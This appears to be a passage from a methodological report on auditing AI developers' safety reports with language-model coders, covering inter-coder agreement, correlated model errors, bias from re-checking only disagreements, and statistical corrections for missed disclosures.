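Independent coders should not see the model's answers either. The best evidence is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Some saw a language model's suggested labels before choosing their own. They were no faster, but they felt more confident and often accepted the suggestions. The model's F1, a measure of overlap, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels when scored against their answers than against those of people who had worked without suggestions.

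This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to save time by having people correct a model's answers to create the reference standard. The experiment used subjective labels, and the effect is presumably smaller when coders copy a benchmark score from a table than when they judge whether a description is detailed enough.

The two coders in *Frontier Lag* were Gringras and Salahshoor themselves. They coded independently, but both knew the expected results. They had also designed the data items, so they may have shared an understanding of the codebook that an outsider would not get from reading it. A prompt's author can have a similar advantage. In *The As-If Machine*, a study of AI-assisted storytelling, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked a model's coding against two raters who could not see its labels. The model's labels more closely matched those of the rater who had written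 the prompt. At least one coder in a report audit should therefore be someone who wrote neither the codebook nor the prompt. Hiding the developer's identity from the coders would also be useful, but this is rarely possible because the model's name appears throughout the report.

### Minimum agreement in *Frontier Lag*

Gringras and Salahshoor registered a minimum kappa of 0.80 for factual items and 0.75 for items that take more judgment.

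| Data item | Minimum | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Field of research | 0.80 | 0.888 |
| Does the paper compare the model with people? | 0.80 | 0.822 |
| Primary model tested | 0.80 | 0.681 |
| How favorable is the conclusion? (4 categories) | 0.75 | 0.767 |
| Is the conclusion about AI in general? | 0.75 | 0.760 |
| Type of task (12 categories) | 0.75 | 0.692 |
| Type of task (10 categories) | 0.75 | 0.755 |

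The values for type of task come from 206 papers and the others from 177. The full human-coded sample had 450 papers, but both coders judged only 177 of them eligible. Adjudication raised the number to 231, which suggests that the coders had disagreed about the eligibility of at least 54 papers. The kappas exclude those papers, which may have been harder to code than the rest. If so, agreement on the full reference standard would be lower than the values in the table.

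Two of the passes are very narrow. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.86 for the 0.760, so the true value could easily be below the minimum. Getting the whole interval above the minimum would have taken far more papers or much closer agreement.

Some teams don't set a minimum level of agreement between coders. Mei and colleagues trained their coders for three weeks, with practice papers and individual feedback, but measured agreement on only five papers. The kappa for yes-or-no questions was 0.51. After training, each coder read a separate batch of papers, though one of the lead authors checked 105 of those papers.

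### Why "primary model" failed

Recording which model a paper tested is hard when the paper compares several, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Llama model, because none of them is obviously the primary one. The registered plan was to take the tested model with the highest score on the Epoch index, but the coders picked the most advanced model that the abstract named as tested or, failing that, the one that the findings focused on. Two careful people could easily choose differently, particularly since neither was looking up index scores.

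The resulting kappa of 0.681 was below the plan's minimum, so Gringras and Salahshoor should have stopped, revised the coding scheme or the extraction process, and validated it again before going on. They did not, because the check as they ran it produced 0.896.

Before comparing the two coders' choices, the check replaced both with the same model for each paper. This was the model with the highest index score among those chosen by either coder or listed by any of three language models. If one coder had picked GPT-4o and the other Claude 3 Opus, for example, both answers became the same model. The coders therefore agreed automatically on the 158 of 177 papers where both had named a model. Only one coder had named a model in 14 of the remaining papers, and neither had in the other 5.

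Gringras and Salahshoor now describe the published kappa of 0.896 as agreement on whether the paper names a model at all, but it is too high even for that question. Both coders said yes for 158 papers and no for 5, and they disagreed on 14. Kappa for a yes-or-no item would therefore be about 0.38, because nearly every paper names a model and the coders would usually agree by chance. The published value is apparently much higher because the calculation kept each model's name as a separate category, which reduces the agreement expected by chance.

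Testing the agreement check on random answers would have exposed the fault. Two coders who picked models at random would have scored about as well as the real coders if they left the same papers blank. An auditor can write the check before the coders start and confirm that random answers fail it.

After finding the problem, Gringras and Salahshoor applied the registered rule mechanically to the lists of models that DeepSeek had extracted. They could not repeat the human check, because each coder had recorded one model per paper rather than a list. They did test how much the definition matters. The median gap is 10.45 points under the registered rule, 12.63 using the model DeepSeek considered primary, and 14.01 using the tested model furthest behind. The typical paper tested a model behind the best available one under all three definitions, but the size of the gap depends on a definition that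 the coders never tested.

### A second missed stop and a merged category

The plan also called for stopping if three language models gave exactly the same answer on fewer than 80% of papers for any factual item. On the "primary model" item, they matched on 80 of 101 papers (79.2%), but Gringras and Salahshoor again did not stop.

The other two factual items passed only because the calculation left out papers for which any of the three models had given no answer. If missing answers count as disagreements, agreement falls from 87.8% to 76.7% for the field of research and from 89.2% to 77.3% for the comparison with people, so both items fail. For the primary model, it falls to 53.3%. A plan has to specify how to count missing answers.

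The coders also missed the minimum on type of task, with a kappa of 0.692 for twelve categories. Gringras and Salahshoor then merged answering clinical questions with diagnosis, and writing code with analyzing it, which left ten categories and raised kappa to 0.755, just above the minimum. The merger is sensible, since the categories in each pair are hard to tell apart. But merging categories can never lower percent agreement, and they calculated the new kappa from the same answers that had led them to merge. The proper test would give the coders new papers and the shorter list. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, had sorted the coders' descriptions into the categories, so some of the measured agreement may also reflect its sorting.

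### Who settles the disagreements

The two coders, Gringras and Salahshoor, had 166 disagreements to settle across six items. The plan was for an independent third reviewer to settle them, but a language model did so instead, applying the codebook under Gringras's direction. The plan also called for a public log of the decisions, but the log is available only on request, so most readers cannot see how often the decisions matched Gringras's original coding.

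We can measure the effect on the main finding about abstracts because Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with each coder's answers as the reference standard. All three figures include a correction for the extraction model's errors.

| Answers treated as correct | Abstracts with conclusions about AI in general |
|---|---|
| One coder's | 50.2% |
| Adjudicated | 52.5% |
| The other coder's | 58.6% |

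The two coders' answers give results 8.4 percentage points apart, on an item that had passed its agreement check. The published 95% interval for the adjudicated figure is 47.3% to 57.9%, and one coder's result is outside it. An interval calculated from a single set of adjudicated answers does not include the uncertainty about who was right. Here that uncertainty doesn't change the broad conclusion that about half of abstracts generalize. It would matter more if an audit of safety reports ranked developers, because a few percentage points could change the order.

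Other teams have used more independent adjudicators. In *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, a third annotator settled conflicting labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, experts judged pairs of labels, one from a language model and one from the existing reference standard, in random order and without knowing which was which. An adjudicator who doesn't know where each label came from cannot favor a colleague or mark down the model.

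### Documents that the model has already rejected

Gringras and Salahshoor drew their human-coded sample only from papers that a language model had already selected. Coders checking such a sample can find papers that the model included by mistake, but not eligible papers that it rejected. Kappa is also useless for comparing the model's selections with the coders', because the model selected every paper in the sample.

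Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the problem and have left a human check of rejected papers for the next version. The extraction model rejected 93,729 candidates. If it was wrong about only 3% of them, it missed about 2,800 papers, equal to 15% of the number it included. They also looked for papers that their keyword search had missed, and estimated that the search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two topic areas. But a language model also judged relevance in that check, so the check would miss any kind of paper that the model tends to reject.

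Mei and colleagues had three language models vote on which papers involved human evaluation, then checked a random 50 of the rejected papers by hand. Three of the 50 did involve human evaluation. Mei and colleagues call this a false negative rate of about 6%, but it is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of eligible papers that the models missed. The two shares are close in their study because the models rejected about as many papers at that step as they accepted. In *Frontier Lag*, rejected papers outnumber accepted ones five to one. If 6% of those rejections were wrong, the model would have missed about 23% of the eligible papers, even if every paper it accepted was eligible.

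The main human check in *Order in the Evaluation Court* also couldn't show whether the language models had wrongly rejected any papers. Three models voted on whether each of 14,171 papers was about generating text, and kept 8,665. The team then drew 110 papers at random from those 8,665, and two researchers independently read each one. The final human judgment was that about a quarter of the 110 were not about generating text. The question was hard for people too, as the two researchers agreed on only 82% of the papers.

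In a further check that partly addresses the gap, two annotators read 120 papers that the models had rejected, and both agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. If the models were wrong about the other three, they wrongly rejected about 2.5% of all the papers they turned down, or roughly 140 papers. With a sample of 120, the true rate could be as high as 7%. That is still a reasonably good result, and the check used only a few more papers than the main one.

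### What a report audit should copy and change

A report audit may not need a model to select the documents, since the auditor can list the major developers' reports by hand. But if a model lists the safety tests in a 200-page report and people check only the tests on that list, nobody will notice the ones it left out. Two people should therefore read some reports in full and make their own lists. They should also search the reports for a random sample of the items that the model marked "not reported", since a mistake there amounts to falsely accusing the developer of leaving something out.

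The registered minimum values and the decision to publish the failures are both worth copying. Without them, nobody outside the team would know that the coders had disagreed about the primary model. Recalculating the main result with each coder's answers is also worth copying, because it requires no new coding and shows readers how much the coders' disagreements affect that result.

The coding of the primary model needs to change so that coders of model reports record every version named for each test. They should leave any choice between versions to a rule that a computer can apply afterwards, so that the recorded answers will still be usable if the auditor changes the rule.

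The adjudicator should be a third person who has not coded the reports. They should see the two answers in random order, without names, next to the passages each coder copied. Model reports are public, so the log of decisions can usually be published too. Someone other than the coders should run the agreement check and have the authority to stop the extraction. In *Frontier Lag*, the people who would have had to halt the project were also its authors and coders, and the result they saw was a pass.

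## When language models check language models

In *Frontier Lag*, two human coders read the papers before a language model settled their disagreements. Other projects give more of this work to models. A model can replace the second coder, the adjudicator or both, and the project will still have several coders, an agreement figure and a final answer for every item. However, the coders may all make the same mistakes.

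### Three models and a majority vote

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 AI models without human coders. Its scoring form covers topics such as training data, child safety and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). For each topic, software searches the web for relevant passages, then three language models separately label the documentation "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label counts. The text gives 23 topics but the published form lists 36, so the scoring took between 3,450 and 5,400 labels. It cost less than $3 in total, or less than a tenth of a cent per label.

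The paper does not compare the pipeline with human coders, name the three models, or report how often the models agreed. It also has no rule for a topic that receives three different labels. Mamirov and colleagues write that they "validated" the pipeline on vision, multimodal, open-source and closed-source models, but running it on a variety of documents doesn't show that the labels were right.

Without such a check, the results are hard to interpret. The largest gap is in tests for deceptive behavior, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Developers may have published little about deception, the search may have missed passages deep inside long PDFs, or the three models may have labeled a reasonable description "mentioned" because nobody had defined how much detail "detailed" requires. A person could have distinguished these explanations by checking a sample of the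 "absent" and "mentioned" labels against the full reports.

### How much the extra votes are worth

A majority vote corrects mistakes only when the voters make different ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language models err together when judging which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each judged 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs correctly. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that one model's mistakes don't help predict another's.

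For example, if two models are each right on 92 of 100 items and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about five items, and each will be wrong alone on about three. Comparing their answers would therefore expose only about 40% of either model's mistakes, rather than the 92% it would expose if their errors were independent.

A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of coders:

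effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of coders and r is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, the formula gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. This measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. In the same tests, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Small open models made different mistakes from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07, but they made many more. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to six leading models, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. Without the small models, the three leading models from different companies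 were right 93.3% of the time.

Unanimous answers can be wrong too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. An audit that asks whether a description is detailed enough also includes many questions on which people disagree.

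The evidence on copying facts from articles is more encouraging. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), asking one model repeatedly barely changed its agreement with human reviewers. A vote across different models raised agreement by 3.0 percentage points, to 92.1%, with three runs and by 4.1 points with five. Voting helped less with choosing which papers belong in a review. The models in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* agreed well with one another on that task (an AC1 of 0.864) but were often wrong, so combining them could add little.

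### One author and several Claude models

Zhu (2026) also used language models as coders in *Silent Revision*, but reported far more about how they performed. The study examined whether AI developers tell readers when they change a commitment in their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

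For each commitment, the coder records whether it changed materially, what happened to it (for example, the developer strengthened, weakened or removed it) and whether the developer announced the change in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog. The three main answers to the last question are "announced", "partially announced" and "silent". A change is "partially announced" if the developer mentions the commitment or its general topic in that account without saying what changed or in which direction.

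This item is the hardest of the three. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the timing changed, but not that the discussions may become less frequent. This change was coded as announced at first, and as partially announced in the final coding.

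Claude Fable 5.1 assisted with the first pass through all 710 rows and copied out the passages behind each answer. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually, including those where the model had marked a material change as low-confidence. Zhu accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one.

Next, the same model coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing any earlier codes. The three runs agreed with one another on whether a change was announced at an alpha of 0.86. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was lower, at 0.69 to 0.71, mainly because the model used "partially announced" much more often than Zhu had.

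Zhu responded by re-examining the 249 rows on which any run differed from the existing code. Fresh copies of the model then coded those rows without seeing Zhu's answers, and Zhu reviewed the 92 rows where they disagreed. These steps changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced, and raised agreement with the three runs to between 0.84 and 0.85.

That increase is weak evidence that the codes had improved. Zhu reconsidered only answers that the model disputed, and switching to the model's answer raises agreement whether or not the model is right. Many of the changes may well be correct, since Zhu recorded a reason for each decision and published the passages. But no one rechecked the other 461 rows at this stage. The earlier spot check had changed only one row in 45, which suggested that nearly all the accepted rows were sound. Yet the re-examination changed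 three of the four accepted rows quoted in the paper's appendix. Four rows chosen as examples can't give an error rate, but they show that the spot check made the accepted rows look more reliable than they were.

As a last check, two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 50 commitments. They matched the final codes almost perfectly on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00) and reached an alpha of 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. The table shows the models' results on the announcement item, counting only rows where a coder had to choose among the three answers.

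| Coders compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The three repeat runs with one another | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| The repeat runs with the final codes | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.79 |
| Opus 5.5 with the final codes | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 0.60 |

The last two values are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. They are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals from about 0.3 to 0.8, because they come from only 33 rows. In both halves of the table, the models agree with one another more than with Zhu's final codes. The models may share a misreading of the codebook, or Zhu may apply it in a way that other readers would not.

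Two more models can't show which explanation is right. An independent human coder could help, but the study had none. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and made every final decision. The other coders were all Claude models, whose developer wrote some of the frameworks. Zhu calls the lack of an independent human coder the study's most consequential limitation and has published the 50-commitment package so that someone independent can code it.

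### Which findings survived

Zhu also published the main results from before the re-examination, so readers can see how much the results depended on the disputed codes. Unlike the lenient measure, the strict measure treats partial announcements as silent.

| Finding | Before | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that are silent, strict measure | 67% | 64% |
| Material changes that are silent, lenient measure | 53% | 30% |
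| Changes to existing commitments that weaken, remove or relocate them | 77% | 75% |
| Silent weakenings compared with silent strengthenings, strict | 75% and 50% | 70% and 52% |
| Silence in narrative accounts compared with itemized ones, strict | 74% and 63% | 70% and 61% |

The strict rate and the share of weakenings hardly changed. They were also fairly similar with the two other Claude models. On the 50-commitment sample, the strict rates from those models' codes were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from the final codes. The shares of weakenings were 78% and 77%, compared with 85%.

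The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. A newspaper could have reported the 53% figure as "developers don't mention half of their changes", but 30% would not support that headline. The apparent advantage of itemized changelogs over narrative announcements also weakened, and Zhu no longer treats it as established.

As Zhu says, the finding that developers are quieter about weakenings than about strengthenings survived the re-examination. But it depends entirely on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, which the coders disagreed about most. By the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent, which is practically no difference. Zhu doesn't report this comparison using the other two models' codes, and a sample of 50 would be too small to settle it anyway.

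Zhu also makes a small mistake in saying that the corrections in the first review went against the strict finding. Of the 56 changed announcement codes, 46 went from silent to partially announced, which doesn't change the strict rate, and 8 went from announced to partially announced, which raises it. The direction matters because the person correcting the codes also had the hypothesis. The effect is small, but an independent adjudicator would have made the direction less important.

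### The bias of re-checking only disagreements

Re-examining disputed answers saves time and is a good way to find mistakes. But calculating the model's accuracy from the corrected answers is misleading.

Suppose a model and a human reference standard each answer 100 yes-or-no items. When both are wrong about such an item, their answers match.

| Who is right | Items | After re-checking only the disagreements |
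|---|---|---|
| Both | 88 | Counted as right |
| Neither | 8 | Counted as right, because nobody looks |
| Only the reference | 2 | Counted as the model's mistakes |
| Only the model | 2 | Counted as right, after the team corrects the reference |

The model's true accuracy is 90%. Before any re-checking, it matches the reference on 96 of 100 items. An expert then correctly resolves the four disagreements, which improves the reference standard but raises the model's measured accuracy to 98%, further from its true accuracy.

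The bias grows with the number of shared mistakes, so it is especially serious when one model checks another. If two models with the accuracy and error correlation in the earlier example checked each other this way, each would appear to be about 97% accurate instead of 92%.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which covers tests that return a positive or negative result. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even if they are resolved perfectly. It adds that repeating the test on the disputed cases gives no useful information about the test's performance. The same objection applies to having fresh copies of a model re-code disputed rows, although Zhu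 also checked those rows against the documents.

Studies of data extraction use the practice too. In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, two researchers coded ten studies and agreed on the answers. They reconsidered their coding wherever ChatGPT consistently disagreed with it, then treated the revised answers as correct. This could raise ChatGPT's score by correcting human mistakes that it had exposed, while any mistake it shared with the researchers would still be counted as a correct answer.

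The team can fix this by also re-checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example, an expert might check 24 of the 96 matching answers and find two wrong. Each checked answer represents four, so the team would estimate eight shared mistakes. Adding the model's two known mistakes gives an accuracy of 90%, which is the model's true accuracy.

A real audit would need a larger sample. With two mistakes in 24 checks, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 73% to 96%. If an audit had 10,000 answers in the same proportions, checking 300 agreements would narrow the interval to about 86% to 93%. That is a lot of reading, but far less than a second person would have to do to code everything.

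### When the human answers may be worse

So far, this report has focused on protecting the human reference standard from the model. Some researchers have the opposite worry, that good models are scored as wrong when they disagree with mediocre human coding. Human extractors' error rates make this plausible. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, an AI system extracted data with 93.1% accuracy and people with 79.7%, measured against answers settled by blinded adjudicators.

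Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same pattern of agreement. *OpenExtract* (2026) compared two researchers with three language models on ten health papers. The researchers agreed more with each other than with the models, and the models likewise agreed more with each other. The paper treats this as a hint of bias in the models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), which used human-coded data on 536 simulations of COVID-19, argues that when two models agree with each other but not with the human answer, the human answer may be wrong. Either could be true, and it's impossible to tell which from the agreement figures alone. Items where the models agree with each other but not with the human answer are worth rechecking, and in the *Self-prompting* study, agreement among models helped expose errors in a human-made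 data set.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to compare human and model labels without knowing which was which. Three trained people and five models had labeled 2,560 messages exchanged between schoolteachers and an AI assistant. They used a codebook with 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and could give a message several codes or none.

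The models did badly on the usual test, agreement with human coders. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of codes both gave a message by the number that at least one of them gave. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

The expert, a former teacher with a doctorate in education who had not taken part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets, 555 of which paired a person's codes with a model's. The expert had a clear preference in 515 of those 555, choosing the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%). That difference could easily be chance, but how often the expert preferred the model's codes varied widely from model to model.

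| Model | Agreement with human coders | Preferred to a human coder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The results also varied by code. The expert preferred the set containing "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to students at different levels) 86% of the time when only a person had applied it, but 27% of the time when only a model had. The models were applying the code too freely. For "ELA Skills Development", which covers English language arts, the expert favored the human application 30% of the time and the model's 61%, even though the human coders agreed fairly well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a bias toward applying some codes too narrowly. They count 12 codes on which the models did better and 15 that still need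 people.

The overall result is a problem for anyone who treats agreement with people as a measure of quality. The expert did not find human coding clearly better, though a reader who saw only the 0.52 and the 0.30 would have concluded that it was.

The evidence that human consensus was wrong on particular codes is weaker. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a set could win because of its other codes. Each comparison also used one person's answers, which the other human coders may not have shared. Narrow coding does not explain the whole pattern. If people had applied "ELA Skills Development" only in the clearest cases, the expert should have agreed with them when they did apply it, but the expert rejected most of those cases. The typical code had only about 18 disputed comparisons. All the judgments came from one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert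 might have sided with the human coders.

In this study, the two models that agreed least with people were also the two that the expert liked least. Agreement with people would therefore have been a reasonable way to rule out weak models, but not to decide whether the best models were worse than people.

### What this means for a report audit

How much either worry matters depends on whether the item is a stated fact or a judgment. When a person and a model disagree about a stated fact, sometimes the model has found the answer and the person has missed it, so there is no need to favor either one as long as somebody reads the passage. When the item is a judgment of adequacy, several people or several models can agree because they share a habit.

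Neither worry is a reason to leave people out. The best evidence that some models can match trained coders comes from a person who read 855 comparisons. Without that work, we would not know that Claude Opus did well on this codebook and Claude Haiku did not. The Transparency Atlas has no such evidence for its three models, and *Silent Revision* has none for the item its coders disagreed on most.

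A report audit could use the same blind comparison on a smaller scale, with an independent adjudicator who can accept both answers or reject both. The sample should include items on which the coders agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes they share. Judgments of adequacy need at least two adjudicators, so that the result doesn't depend on one expert's opinion.

Hiding the source of each answer matters even more if the adjudicator is a model. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from a translation of a book by Raymond Queneau and the other from GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. Models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, respectively. The effect on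 an audit may be smaller, because literary style is much more a matter of taste than the contents of a safety report, but removing the labels takes very little effort.

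## From checked extractions to a published finding

Once people have coded a test sample, an auditor knows roughly how often the model is wrong on each data item. The auditor then has to decide which of the model's thousands of unchecked answers are fit to publish. The auditor should decide this separately for each item, because Oami and colleagues found that the same model can be much better at some items than at others.

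### A rule for each item

Flemyng, Cochrane's head of research integrity, describes in *Right tool, right job* how the RAISE guidance sorts uses of AI into five levels, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable". Every tool based on a language model currently falls under "proceed with mitigations", which means reviewers must either check its output or test it within their own review. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, call checking the output verification and testing the tool validation. An audit needs validation to find out how much verification each item requires.

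There is no agreed standard for when AI data extraction is good enough. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called CESAR, which will test AI tools in about 15 Cochrane review updates and drop those that perform badly. According to Flemyng, a data extraction tool must be dropped if its sensitivity is below 92%, or if more than 3% of its answers contain major errors. Gartlehner and colleagues define a major error as one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. The limits draw partly on a survey of 92 people, who expected AI extraction to find about 95% of the data (Flemyng, 2025, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*).

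These limits are demanding. In the earlier comparison, sensitivity was 89.4% for Claude plus a human checker and 86.5% for people working alone, so both would have failed.

An auditor can instead derive limits from the harm a mistake would do, measured in hours of work. A check is worth making if the chance that an answer is wrong, multiplied by the harm of publishing the mistake, exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose a full search for one missing item takes 15 minutes, and falsely stating that a developer left it out does harm equal to 20 hours of work, counting corrections and lost trust. The search is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1.25%. A wrong number of test questions might do harm equal to only half an hour, because it barely changes an average. If comparing the number with the quoted passage takes two minutes, the check is worthwhile only when more than about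 7% of such answers are wrong.

This reasoning leads to different rules for different items:

| What the test sample showed | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes almost no mistakes, and a mistake would do little harm | Number of questions in a test | The model works alone, and a person checks a random sample |
| The answers it finds are right, but it misses many | Number of runs | A person compares each answer with the quoted passage and searches the report for each missing one |
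| People agree with one another, but the model often differs from them | Whether the tested version was the released one | Two people code the item |
| People disagree with one another | Whether a description is "sufficient" | Nobody codes it until the team has rewritten the rule |

The first rule takes more evidence than it seems to, because a model that makes no mistakes on 60 test answers could still have a true error rate as high as 5%. The auditor should write down the limits before seeing the results, for the same reason as with minimum agreement values.

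### Why "not reported" needs a full search

Report audits usually find that a developer did not disclose something, so the coder's most important mistakes are the items it misses. Suppose the reports contain 700 of 1,000 items, and the coder finds 89.4% of those 700, the figure for Claude with a human checker, without reporting any item that isn't there. It would record 626 items as present and 374 as absent, but 74 of those 374 are in the reports. About one in five recorded absences would therefore be wrong.

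The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, shows that this share depends heavily on how much the reports contain:

| Items in the reports, of 1,000 | Recorded as absent | Wrongly recorded as absent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 732 | 32 (4%) |
| 700 | 374 | 74 (20%) |
| 900 | 195 | 95 (49%) |

When the same coder checks every developer, the developer that discloses the most has the highest proportion of false gaps among those recorded against it. For a developer that disclosed 900 items, about half of the recorded gaps would be false.

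A person should search the whole document before the auditor publishes any "not disclosed". An ordinary check of the model's answers is not enough, because the 89.4% already includes one. The searcher should go through each report once with a list of every item marked "not disclosed", including the appendices, the footnotes and any tables that are images. If the searcher finds 86.5% of what the coder missed, about 10 of the 74 mistakes will remain, and 3% of the published "not disclosed" findings will be wrong. That estimate is probably optimistic, since whatever made an item hard for the model to find may also make it hard for a person.

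For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to help find companies' disclosures and reviewed by hand everything the agents retrieved. This review catches errors in what the agents retrieved but not disclosures they missed. For the index's first edition, in 2023, the team also sent companies their scores so that they could rebut them. A company has good reason to point out a disclosure that the auditor overlooked, but little reason to mention a point it received by mistake.

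### Correcting a measured share

Some findings do not name anyone. If an auditor wants to publish only the share of items that developers disclose, a formula can correct that share for the coder's known error rates. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

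Suppose the coder records 40% of items as disclosed, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is 0.35 / 0.75, or 46.7%. If the reports disclose 467 of 1,000 items, the coder correctly records 80% of those as disclosed, or about 373. It also wrongly records 5% of the other 533 as disclosed, or about 27. The total is 400, which matches the recorded 40%.

The correction gives the right total but doesn't show which 93 items the coder missed. It can therefore support "developers disclose about 47% of these items" but not "this developer did not disclose its number of runs". Gringras and Salahshoor likewise corrected for model errors in a figure about a whole collection, the share of abstracts that generalize.

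The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimates of the two error rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. An auditor will have the same problem with any item that nearly every report contains, because specificity has to be measured on the few reports that lack it.

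If the measured share is smaller than the coder's assumed rate of false finds, the formula gives a negative number. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended titles exist, had only three non-existent titles for one of its catalogs, and three of the four corrected shares for that catalog fell below zero. The formula is also useless when the model finds nothing, because no correction can recover missed cases from a measured share of zero. In one batch of customer conversations described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

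### Errors that differ by developer

A coder can also create a ranking out of nothing. Suppose two developers both disclose 60% of the items, but the coder reads one developer's reports better than the other's:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True share disclosed | 60% | 60% |
| Coder's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Coder's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Measured share | 56% | 44% |
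| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 0.80 | 68% | 52% |
| Corrected with each developer's own sensitivity | 60% | 60% |

Developer A falsely appears to be 12 points more open than developer B. If an auditor measures the error rates once for all developers and corrects both results with the average sensitivity, the false gap widens to 16 points.

Fiedler (2026) reports an example with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A language model grading their answers put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because it judged Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Applying a shared correction to both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With a separate correction for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but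 it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the estimator with the most favorable result.

Sensitivity could easily differ between developers' reports. The 18 biochemistry articles in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* varied in difficulty for models. Some had tables that contradicted the text, and two were available only as images, whose exponents the text-recognition software garbled. A developer that publishes its scores as pictures of charts could appear less open than one that types them into a table.

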